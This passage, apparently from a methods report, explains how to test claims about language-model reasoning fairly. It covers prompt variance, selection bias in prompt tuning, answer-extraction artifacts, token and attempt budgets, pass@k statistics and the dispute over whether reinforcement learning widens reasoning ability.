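A tester also needs to know how much a score varies when the prompt stays the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that controls sampling. On a contest with 30 problems, scores varied by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. A ten-point difference between two prompts, each run once on 30 problems, is very weak evidence that the wording matters. Sometimes the wording matters little, as in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026),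 where five versions of the standing instructions changed a small model's accuracy on MATH-500 "only modestly".

### Task demands

A test can also be hard because of requirements unrelated to the skill in question. Developmental psychologists call these task demands. In Piaget's number test, for example, a child has to work out what the experimenter is asking. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands hurt weaker models more, using 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

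In one of Hu and Frank's problems, the total price of a coat and a chair is $13. The chair is $10 more expensive, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The answer is $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. In the high-demand version, the model had to write the answer. In the low-demand version, they only checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the intuitive one. They made the same comparison for puzzles about number patterns. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model a question about a text with reading its probabilities directly.

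The low-demand versions generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. Statistical tests supported this pattern in three of the four areas, all except the chair-and-coat problems. The gap also shrank during one model's training, in both areas where Hu and Frank tested this.

Guessing could explain part of the pattern in comparisons where only one version offers options. A model with no ability gets half of two-way choices right but almost no written answers, so the gap between its two scores is large. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both versions have two options, but its result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

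Larni and colleagues later measured a different obstacle, the tokenization problem behind the "strawberry" mistakes. They gave eight open models simple tasks about the characters in English words and in random strings of the same length. A token holds about 3.2 characters of an English word but 1.9 of a random string. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference. If unfamiliar text had been the main difficulty, the English words should have been easier.

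The parties can reduce the task demands in a standard prompt set, though not remove them all, by including at least one undemanding answer format and leaving out requirements unrelated to the claim, such as a strict file format.

### One prompt, a random draw or a tuned prompt

Once the parties have a set of prompts, they can use one fixed prompt for every model, draw prompts at random, or tune a prompt for each model.

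A single fixed prompt takes little work to run and is easy to check, and public leaderboards often use one, but it may suit one model better than another. A tester can look for this by adding a few other prompts and stating beforehand how small a difference would count as none. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes such a design for eight models and the US law school admission test. The prompts ranged from a bare question to a detailed method with an expert persona, and the study set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. Setting a margin is better than only reporting "no significant difference", which can also result from testing too few questions.

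A random draw, as in the 60-problem test, suits a claim about an ordinary prompt, and neither party can win through one lucky wording. But the average includes the clumsy prompts, so the result can be poor even if one prompt in the set works well.

Tuning fits the claim that some prompt within the budget works. It can be done by hand or with a prompt optimizer, a program that proposes instructions or worked examples, scores them on sample problems and keeps the best. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a model for a product should tune a prompt for each candidate, because companies tune the prompts they use. They did so for five models from 2024 on eight tasks. The rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. On grade-school mathematics,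 a small open model took first place from a larger commercial one. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, so some of these changes in rank may be due to chance. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found a similar change among newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor on 559 chess puzzles and finished ahead of both after tuning.

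Asking a model to reason step by step may achieve most of what tuning the prompt can. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. The leaderboard's standard prompt averaged 60.5%, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning averaged 66.2%, and two optimizers averaged 66.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained 12.6 points from its best method, while o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3. This fits Hu and Frank's finding that an awkward test lowers weaker models' scores more, although Aali and colleagues did not set out to study that effect.

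Even this result depends on the baseline prompt. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) added "Let's think step by step" to 750 reasoning tasks for six models and found no improvement on average. This is probably because their basic prompt already let the models write at any length before a marked final answer, and newer models often reason in writing without being asked. The leaderboard prompt in the study by Aali and colleagues did not ask for reasoning.

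### Choosing a prompt on development problems

The best-scoring prompt scored highest partly by luck, so a tester should check it on new problems, as Mizrahi and colleagues recommend. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Before running anything, divide the problems into development problems and test problems. Keep all the variants of one template on the same side.
2. Fix the list of candidate prompts, or the optimizer and its limits.
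3. Run every candidate on the development problems with the same settings and scoring, and keep all the results.
4. Choose the winner by a rule set in advance, including a rule for ties.
5. Freeze that prompt and run it on the test problems, with the number of attempts that the plan allows.
6. Report the test score as the result, with the development score beside it.

Suppose that 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and that a tester tries each one on 100 problems. The standard deviation of each score is

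σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be about

60 + 1.87 × 4.9 = 69%.

The winning prompt is no better than the others, so it will average about 60% on new problems. A tester who reported the 69% would overstate its average score by about nine points.

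This calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt had its own 100 problems. Researchers usually test all the prompts on the same problems, and many prompts tend to fail on the same hard ones. If *r* is the correlation between two prompts' right-or-wrong results on the same problem, the expected excess shrinks to 1.87 × σ × √(1 − *r*).

| Correlation between prompts | Expected best score on development problems | Expected score on new problems |
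|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

Sharing problems thus reduces the selection bias, but it doesn't make the winning score trustworthy. If the 100 problems happen to be easy, all 20 scores will be too high, and comparing the prompts won't reveal it. More development problems reduce both errors. With 1,000 independent problems per prompt, the best score would average about 63%.

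Prompts usually differ in quality, so tuning brings a real gain as well as a false one. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are again independent. The best development score will average about 73%, and the winning prompt's true accuracy will average about 67%. Testing that prompt on new problems removes the six points due to luck, leaving a real gain of seven points over the average prompt.

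Choosing prompts after seeing the results can inflate the reported effect. A 2023 study of "emotional" prompts, such as "This is very important to my career", reported a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing the best of the emotional phrases. When they averaged the study's results over all the phrases, the improvement on the same group of tasks was 4.42%.

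Development problems also help the model, so a fair report has to count them. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2021) pointed out that earlier studies claimed that models learned a task from a few examples in the prompt, but used many additional examples to choose that prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only those few examples, the selected prompts did only slightly better than random ones. A claim that a model succeeds "with three examples" is therefore misleading if the tester needed 300 labeled problems to choose those three.

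Aali and colleagues' optimizers had no access to the test problems. They took worked examples from training problems and compared candidate prompts on at most 100 separate validation problems. But the study's "best-performing prompt" for each model is the method that scored highest on the test problems, so those figures include some selection bias. This bias is probably small, since the step-by-step prompt alone accounts for nearly all of the average gain.

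### Equal effort on both sides

Comparisons also need a rule that both models get the same elicitation effort. If a tester tries 20 prompts on one model and only one on an equally good model, selection bias alone can put the first model nine points ahead. The second model can also score lower because nobody adapted its only prompt to it. Equal effort means the same number of candidate prompts, development problems and hours of work, and equally careful answer extraction, but the prompts themselves can differ. The rule also applies when a model is compared with an earlier version of itself.

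Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a score well below the one in the developer's official release or in independent standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one had in those other tests. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without any training.

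One of the seven papers reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. If the trained model's score of about 70% is correct, using the better baseline reduces the gain to about 6 points.

That "if" matters because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. A commenter on their LessWrong version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, objected that a better test setup might add 15 points to both models, which would leave the reported gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both in the same setup, which would resolve the question, would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter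 concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested many trained models, along with each one's starting model, in the same setup. Reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to small models that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but it helped some base models more.

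Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, made the comparison in a way that isolates answer format. Lyu generated answers from released models before and after reinforcement learning, then scored the same answers twice. The first scoring used extraction programs from public code, several of which look for the final answer in a LaTeX box, the notation that mathematicians use to frame a result. The second used a single program that also accepted an answer stated in ordinary text. If *g*₁ is the gain from training under the first scoring and *g*₂ the gain under the second, the share due to format is

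(*g*₁ − *g*₂) / *g*₁.

On one set of science questions, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points under an extractor that read only boxed answers, but by 9.8 points under Lyu's extractor. The untrained model had often written the correct answer in a sentence instead of a box, so the first extractor missed it. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, switching to Lyu's extractor cut the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, which means 82% of the reported gain came from answer format.

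Asking for a box in the prompt reduced this share only to 79%, so an unclear instruction can't be the whole problem. The share was 77% when measured with independent language-model readers, so Lyu's program isn't the only source of the result either. The finding is limited because some of the extraction programs were never meant for these benchmarks, Lyu did not reproduce the published evaluations, and a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different method showed almost no format gain.

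Neglected baselines are also a problem outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them under-reported how well the standard methods did.

A protocol can guard against this by requiring the parties to save every raw answer. Anyone can then rescore both models with a different extraction rule, with almost no extra work. The parties should also include in the plan a known score for the weaker model, if one exists, and what they will do if the test result falls far short of it.

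### Searching for prompts that fail

A skeptic may also want to search for wordings that make the model fail. Such a search can refute the claim that a model succeeds under every reasonable rewording, but it needs safeguards, because an odd prompt may change the problem and a scoring program may misread the answer. Li proposed an audit-constrained protocol for this kind of search in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (May 2026).

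The tester first freezes a set of problems with their answers, and a small grammar of prompt parts. Li's grammar has three slots with three options each. One slot opens the prompt with a cue about how to read the problem. Another adds an irrelevant number, a misleading suggestion or no distraction. The third tells the model to answer directly, explain briefly or check for a shortcut. That makes 27 combinations per problem. A program assembles each prompt in a fixed way, so anyone can reconstruct it.

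The tester then runs a set number of prompts and saves every response. A program flags the answers that don't match the key. For each flagged answer, a reviewer checks that the prompt preserved the original problem, that the program extracted the model's real final answer, and that this answer is wrong. Only cases that pass all three checks count as errors. The main result is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of prompts run.

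Li tried this on three small open models. In the audited runs, 552 responses produced 65 mismatches, and the review confirmed 61 as errors. Many of these errors came from repeated prompts. In the largest single-model run, 24 confirmed errors came from 12 distinct prompts.

Li also tested whether an adaptive search, which favored prompt parts that had already produced mismatches, would find more failures than choosing parts at random. With equal budgets, the adaptive search found 30 confirmed errors and the random search found 31. Reporting only the adaptive search's results would have made it look effective. Neither search was really necessary, because 18 problems with 27 combinations each make only 486 prompts, and a tester could run them all.

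The protocol has several limits, most of which Li states. The sets contained only 12 to 18 handwritten problems, chosen to expose mistakes, so the error rates can't be generalized to reasoning as a whole. The grammar covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the search can't show that it found the worst ones. Reviewers looked only at mismatches, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning would go unnoticed. The definition of a confirmed error also doesn't require the model to solve the problem in its original wording, so some of the errors may come from problems that the model can't solve in any form. A skeptic who wants to blame the rewording should add that requirement.

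## Setting the budget of tokens, attempts and prompt search

Li could compare an adaptive search with a random one because both were allowed the same number of prompts. A test of a reasoning claim needs similar limits on the tokens in each attempt, the attempts at each problem, and the prompts that someone tries before the test. Using more of any of these costs money and can raise a score, but they bear on different claims. A model that solves a problem on its only attempt, after 30,000 tokens of reasoning, is better at that problem than a model that is right once in 100 attempts. Neither result is comparable to a success that came after someone spent a week rewriting the prompt.

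| Budget | What the parties state | What they log | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | The maximum, hidden reasoning included; any time limit; how to score an unfinished answer | Tokens used and why each answer ended | Tokens times the price per token |
| Attempts per problem | The number, the sampling settings and the rule for choosing the answer that counts | Every answer, right or wrong | One attempt times the number of attempts, plus any calls used for choosing |
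| Prompt search | The number of prompts or setups, the hours of work and the development problems | Every prompt tried, its score and the time spent | All runs on development problems, plus labor |

### Tokens per attempt

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured the effect of a token limit by stopping models partway through their reasoning and making them choose an answer. On 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. It scored 76.8% without a cut-off, so a budget above 8,192 tokens would have added almost nothing on these questions.

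How a protocol scores unfinished answers can matter more than the token limit. In a second experiment by Carlon and colleagues, again with a limit of 512 tokens, the same model scored 59.7% when it had to choose an answer at the cut-off. It would have scored 18.2% if unfinished answers had counted as wrong.

A tight token limit can also reverse a comparison. Carlon and colleagues tested two OpenAI models with adjustable reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When they cut off high-effort reasoning at the length where low or medium effort had finished, the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. High effort could still score higher if allowed to finish.

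When a model runs out of tokens before it answers, it is easy to conclude wrongly that it lacks the ability being tested. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 36% at recognizing true theorems as true. But the model called only 2.6% of the theorems false, and on 62% it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, so the score is very weak evidence that it can't tell true theorems from false ones.

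Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found the same problem while auditing his own study. He gave eleven models the same prompt, which asked for JSON output, once with a limit of 1,500 tokens and once with a limit of 8,000. Eight models returned invalid JSON at the lower limit, and all eleven returned valid JSON at the higher one. This shows that one setting can make most of a group of models look incapable. It doesn't estimate how often this happens in real evaluations, because Sarkar made the lower limit artificially tight and the task was to extract the structure of a text, not to reason.

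A time limit can have the same effect. Sarkar's original program ended any call after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar had called the DeepSeek and Zhipu models "structurally inaccessible", but he withdrew that finding because the timeout had most likely caused the failures. He could not confirm this because the provider had retired the models. First Proof, an independently run mathematics test, also had a time limit, of 24 hours. If the parties limit time as well as tokens, they should log which limit ended each attempt. Output limits were also an issue in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

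### Attempts and the choice of an answer

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The average of this quantity over all the problems is pass@k. With a 2% chance per attempt, the result at *k* = 100 is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%.

A model that guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance per attempt, and at *k* = 10 it reaches

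1 − 0.75^10 = 94%.

The guesser scores higher with a tenth of the attempts, so a pass@k figure means little unless the reader knows the score expected from chance alone.

Testers usually estimate pass@k from a larger sample. They collect *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* answers would include a correct one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

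If a model gives 10 answers and 2 are correct, a random three of them include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 56/120, or 53%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that this formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the number of answers generated (here 10) is reasonably large compared with the number drawn (here 3). Attempts are not independent when a model revises its earlier work. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a test of formal mathematical proofs, uses the name pass@32 both for 32 sampled proofs and for a sequence of 32 repair turns. Either budget may be reasonable, but a plan has to specify which one it allows.

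The same set of attempts can get very different scores depending on how the final answer is chosen. In the example with a 2% chance, 100 attempts contain two correct answers on average. Pass@k counts the problem as solved if any attempt is correct, as if someone who knew the solution had picked it out. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it will be wrong if the same mistake appears more than a few times. The model can also read its own answers and choose one.

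*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured those differences for five low-cost models on 350 tasks fixed in advance. Test-time computation is the computing a model does while answering rather than during training. A single answer to a mathematics or programming problem could use up to 131,072 tokens. The other setups could use two or four times as much in total, and every call counted toward the limit, including calls to choose or criticize answers. The table gives the average change from a single answer, in percentage points.

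| Tasks | Two answers, chosen by a fixed rule | Three answers, model chooses | One answer, then self-critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming (100) | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Workflows in apps (160) | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

In mathematics, the fixed rule was a majority vote with ties going to the first answer, so a second answer could hardly help. In programming, it was the number of public example cases a program passed. In the last two rows, the models compared plans and carried out one, because their actions changed the environment and could not be undone. Only two models did the revisions, and some models ran no extra setups on the command-line tasks, so the columns don't all average over the same models.

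Adding a third program and a careful choice lowered the programming score by 8.6 points, mostly because the choosing stage returned no usable choice in some runs, which the scoring counted as failures. When Yang and colleagues rescored the same runs, submitting the first available program whenever there was no usable choice, the loss became a 3.6-point gain. They did this after seeing the results, so it is a diagnosis and not a registered finding. A plan that allows several attempts should therefore include a fallback rule for runs with no usable choice.

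The saved programs also allow a direct comparison of the selection rules. The models made 500 programming submissions in this setup.

| Rule for choosing among three programs | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The model chooses; no choice counts as a failure | 376 |
| The model chooses; the first available program is the fallback | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |
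| Someone who knows which programs are correct chooses | 457 |

Public examples recovered nearly everything here because they are a good partial check on a program. Mathematics problems have no such check. On 292 sets of three mathematics answers, the model's own choice with a fallback gave 186 correct submissions and a majority vote gave 182, a difference that could be chance. One of the models, Qwen3-Next, produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 mathematics problems but submitted only 30 of them, so a claimant and a skeptic could accurately report different scores from the same run.

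The negative results for app workflows are weaker evidence because two of the five models often failed to return a plan or a valid choice, one of them in 159 of 160 tasks. Those runs mostly measured whether a model could follow the required format.

### When a large k still measures reasoning

A high pass@k is evidence of reasoning if chance would rarely produce a correct answer in *k* tries. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, uses a 20-sided die to show how chance alone can produce a high pass@k. In 100 rolls, the die lands on a chosen number at least once 99.4% of the time. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports the same effect on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where repeatedly sampling an answer letter quickly drives the pass rate toward 100%.

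Open-ended answers reduce lucky guesses, though perhaps less than people expect. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model picking uniformly among them would be right at least once in 256 tries on 23% of problems, and a model that can rule out most of the range without solving the problem will do better. Luck is far less likely to produce a program that passes hidden tests or a formal proof that a computer checks line by line. For those tasks, pass@k with a large *k* can fairly measure what a model is able to produce. A user with a proof checker can also use it to find the correct proofs among the attempts, and so can benefit from every success that pass@k counts.

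Where a model could reach the right answer by luck, the parties could require a correct argument as well, at least for a random sample of the problems it solved only rarely. Experts would need time to read these arguments, and that time should come out of a budget the parties have agreed on.

The sampling settings affect pass@k too. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested one trained model on 150 problems under 20 combinations of settings and reports pass@64 scores from 29.5% to 46.7%. The settings with the highest pass@64 had a pass@1 of 23.8%, while those with the highest pass@1, 28.4%, had a pass@64 of 37.7%. The range was much smaller in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), where three moderate temperatures gave a pass@256 between 58.3% and 61.4% on AIME problems. Because a pass@k score depends on the model, its sampling settings and the token limit, all three belong in the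 plan.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The choice of *k* was central to a dispute that began in 2025 about reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Models trained this way usually score higher. They may have learned to solve new problems, or they may only have become more reliable on problems the original model could sometimes solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In most tests, both had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model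 led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training doesn't add new reasoning patterns and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. As further evidence, they reported that the problems a trained model solved on one AIME contest were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. Base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, although this test used only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

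The base models could have been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks are good evidence that most of the rare successes came from valid reasoning, but they cover very few AIME problems.

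Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argued this further using a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) summarizes this side of the dispute as holding that the trained model remains stronger after a checker filters out lucky answers.

The sampling method can also change the outcome. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. With 128 samples per question, the base model's performance approached the trained version's as *k* grew but never matched it. When the samples were also spread over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the base model matched the trained version.

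Other studies found the result depends on the task and the training history. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the reverse of Yue's pattern for models that use tools over several turns, with the trained model pulling ahead at *k* = 64 on a small set of problems. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 when it followed the usual training on worked examples, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to an earlier version of the model.

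The averaging method can change which model appears to do better. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports results from 256 attempts per problem by a small base model and its trained version on five mathematics benchmarks. On average across the benchmarks, the base model alone solved 6.3% of problems and the trained model alone solved 5.4%. But this average gives a contest with 30 problems the same weight as a benchmark with 500. In total, the base model alone solved 13 problems and the trained model alone solved 17. Neither model's set of solved problems contains the other's, and the difference between 13 and 17 is well within chance.

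Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked when a crossing of the two curves is more than noise. Separate error bars at each *k* can't establish a crossing, because estimates for neighboring values of *k* reuse the same answers. Yang instead required statistical evidence, across the whole curve at once, that the trained model is ahead at some smaller *k* and behind at some larger one. The retest included four models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four showed a visible crossing, between *k* = 25 and *k* = 74, but only one met the standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for testing several models.

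The token limit also mattered. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. Differences in the table are DeepScaleR's score minus the base model's, in percentage points.

| Token limit | Unfinished answers, base model | Unfinished answers, trained model | Difference at *k* = 1 | Difference at the largest *k* tested | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
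| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (*k* = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (*k* = 256) | Visible, not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (*k* = 64) | Established |

At the lowest token limit, the base model often ran out before finishing, which inflated the trained model's lead. More than half of the trained model's 19-point advantage at *k* = 1 disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish.

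Chen Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training problems, and fixed the analysis before collecting any answers. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at *k* = 1 and lost 2.0 and 2.1 points at *k* = 128. Both crossings from gain to loss met the standard. The test did not establish a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. So the pattern that Yue and colleagues described occurs in some models, but it isn't a general result of reinforcement learning.

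Researchers also disagree about why the loss happens. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, argue that training improves the easier questions at the expense of the hardest. Yang found that hard problems improved on average, and that the loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. On problems like the second, the trained models usually finished normally and repeated the same wrong answer. Such a small group of problems has little effect on pass@1, but it limits pass@k at large *k*, when nearly all the others are solved.

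*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss. In its simplified model, problems draw on the same set of solution strategies. Once those strategies specialize, any update that raises pass@1 must make some problem harder for the model. If the loss reaches the hardest problems, the curves must cross.

The two sides were largely testing different claims. One is that training makes a correct answer more likely on the first attempt. Setting *k* = 1 tests this, and the trained models clearly do better. The other is that training widens the range of problems a model can ever solve, for which a large *k* is the better test, and the results are mixed. Researchers in such a dispute should fix *k* before sampling and still publish the whole curve, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does for *k* = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. All five figures can be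 calculated from the same 256 answers without further sampling.

Money for more answers is usually better spent on new problems than on more answers to the same problems. For the DeepScaleR comparison at 16,000 tokens, Chen Yang estimated that a test with about a million answers would detect the loss 88% of the time if the answers were spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time if they were spread over 1,000.

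### What repeated failure bounds

The search budget matters most when nothing works. Suppose the parties declare a family of prompts, draw 60 at random, and none of them meets the pass mark. If a share *s* of the family works, the chance of drawing 60 failures is (1 − *s*)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

The skeptic can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one prompt in 20 works. The result doesn't show that none works. A family of 1,000 prompts could still contain more than 40 that work. If 5% of prompts work, someone who tries 14 at random has about an even chance of finding one.

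The bound falls slowly as the search grows.

| Failed prompts, none successful | Upper bound on the share that works |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) recommends replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success rate and a credible interval (a range that contains the rate with a stated probability). If every value of *s* is equally likely at the start, then after 60 failures there is a 95% probability that *s* is below 4.8%.

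The calculation depends on drawing prompts at random from the declared family. Sixty prompts that a skeptic picked by hand give no bound for other prompts. The same is true of 60 small variations on one idea, unless the declared family consists of such variations. The bound also applies only within the family. If every prompt in it asks for a direct answer, 60 failures provide no evidence about prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

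Chance failures weaken the bound too. If a working prompt meets the pass mark only half the time, because the model's answers vary, then 60 failures limit *s*/2 to 4.9%, so *s* could be as high as 9.8%. Running each prompt on more problems makes a working prompt less likely to fail by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to attempts. After 128 failures in a row, the upper bound on a model's success rate for that problem is 2.3%, and after 256 it is 1.2%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. Calling a problem "unsolvable" after 128 or 256 failed attempts therefore means only that the model did not solve it within that budget.

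A claimant who tunes prompts on development problems, instead of drawing them at random, can do much better than these bounds suggest. The protocol should then state the search budget in hours and model calls as well as prompts. If such a search fails, there is no simple confidence bound, because the prompts were not a random sample.

### Raising a budget in registered steps

The parties may not know in advance how many tokens or attempts a fair test needs. Starting with a large budget can waste money, while a small one leaves open the objection that more would have worked. The parties can instead register a series of increasing budgets and the rule for moving from one to the next, as in the scheme proposed below. Yang's comparison at 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens shows why this would be useful, although it studied how limits affect results and did not use such a rule.

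The parties could start with a budget of 8,000 tokens per attempt. If more than 5% of the model's answers are unfinished, they raise the budget to 16,000 and then, if necessary, to 32,000. They give a verdict only once the unfinished share is 5% or less. If it is still above 5% at 32,000, they report the score and call the result undecided. Under this rule, the result for the base model in Yang's comparison would have been undecided, with 5.6% of answers still unfinished at the last step.

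This rule doesn't depend on the score. A rule that raises the budget whenever the claimant loses gives the claimant several chances to win. In the 60-problem test with a pass mark of 39, a model that guesses passes 1.4% of the time. If it generates new answers at each of three steps and needs to pass only one, its chance rises to about 4.1%. The parties can allow for this by raising the pass mark to 41 at every step, which lowers the total chance to about 0.9%. A model with real but modest ability will then fail more often.

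Prompt searches can also grow in steps. The parties might draw 20 prompts, then 40 more, then 239 more, and publish the bound after each step if no prompt has worked. The claimant can stop the search by conceding, and the skeptic can stop it by accepting the weaker bound. If a prompt does work, the parties should check it on new problems, since a lucky pass is quite likely with 299 chances.

Using more tokens, attempts or prompts raises the cost of a test, and these increases multiply. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one answer to a mathematics problem from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, cost about 5 cents. At that rate, a test with 60 problems, one prompt and one attempt per problem costs about $3. With 100 attempts per problem it costs about $300, and repeating that for 12 prompts costs about $3,700. Longer tasks are much more expensive. One attempt at a command-line task by Claude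 Opus 5.5 cost $1.93, so 100 attempts at each of 60 such tasks would cost nearly $12,000. For a prompt search, skilled labor may well cost more than the model calls.

The two sides could reasonably split the cost of the first step, with whoever asks for another step paying for it. A claimant who blames a failure on the token limit would then have to decide whether a larger limit is worth paying for, and a skeptic who thinks a success was luck could pay for new problems. This favors the richer side, which is often the company that built the model and can run it at little cost. The registered limit on the number of steps, and a pass mark adjusted for that number, keep that side from buying a favorable verdict by repeating the test. If a skeptic can't afford their share of the first step, the claimant could provide free access to the model without gaining any say over the design.

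The parties should log tokens as well as dollars, because prices change. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, choosing among three of its own answers, solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems at 17.6 cents each, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with single answers at 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, about half the peak rate, its cost fell to 8.8 cents, below that of Opus.

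## Getting claimants and skeptics to agree on one test

Two sides can split the cost of a test only if they agree on which test to run. In the GPT-3 exchange, each side chose its own examples and prompts. Psychologists have a method for such disputes called adversarial collaboration. People who expect opposite results design a study together and commit in advance to publishing it jointly.

### Kahneman's rules

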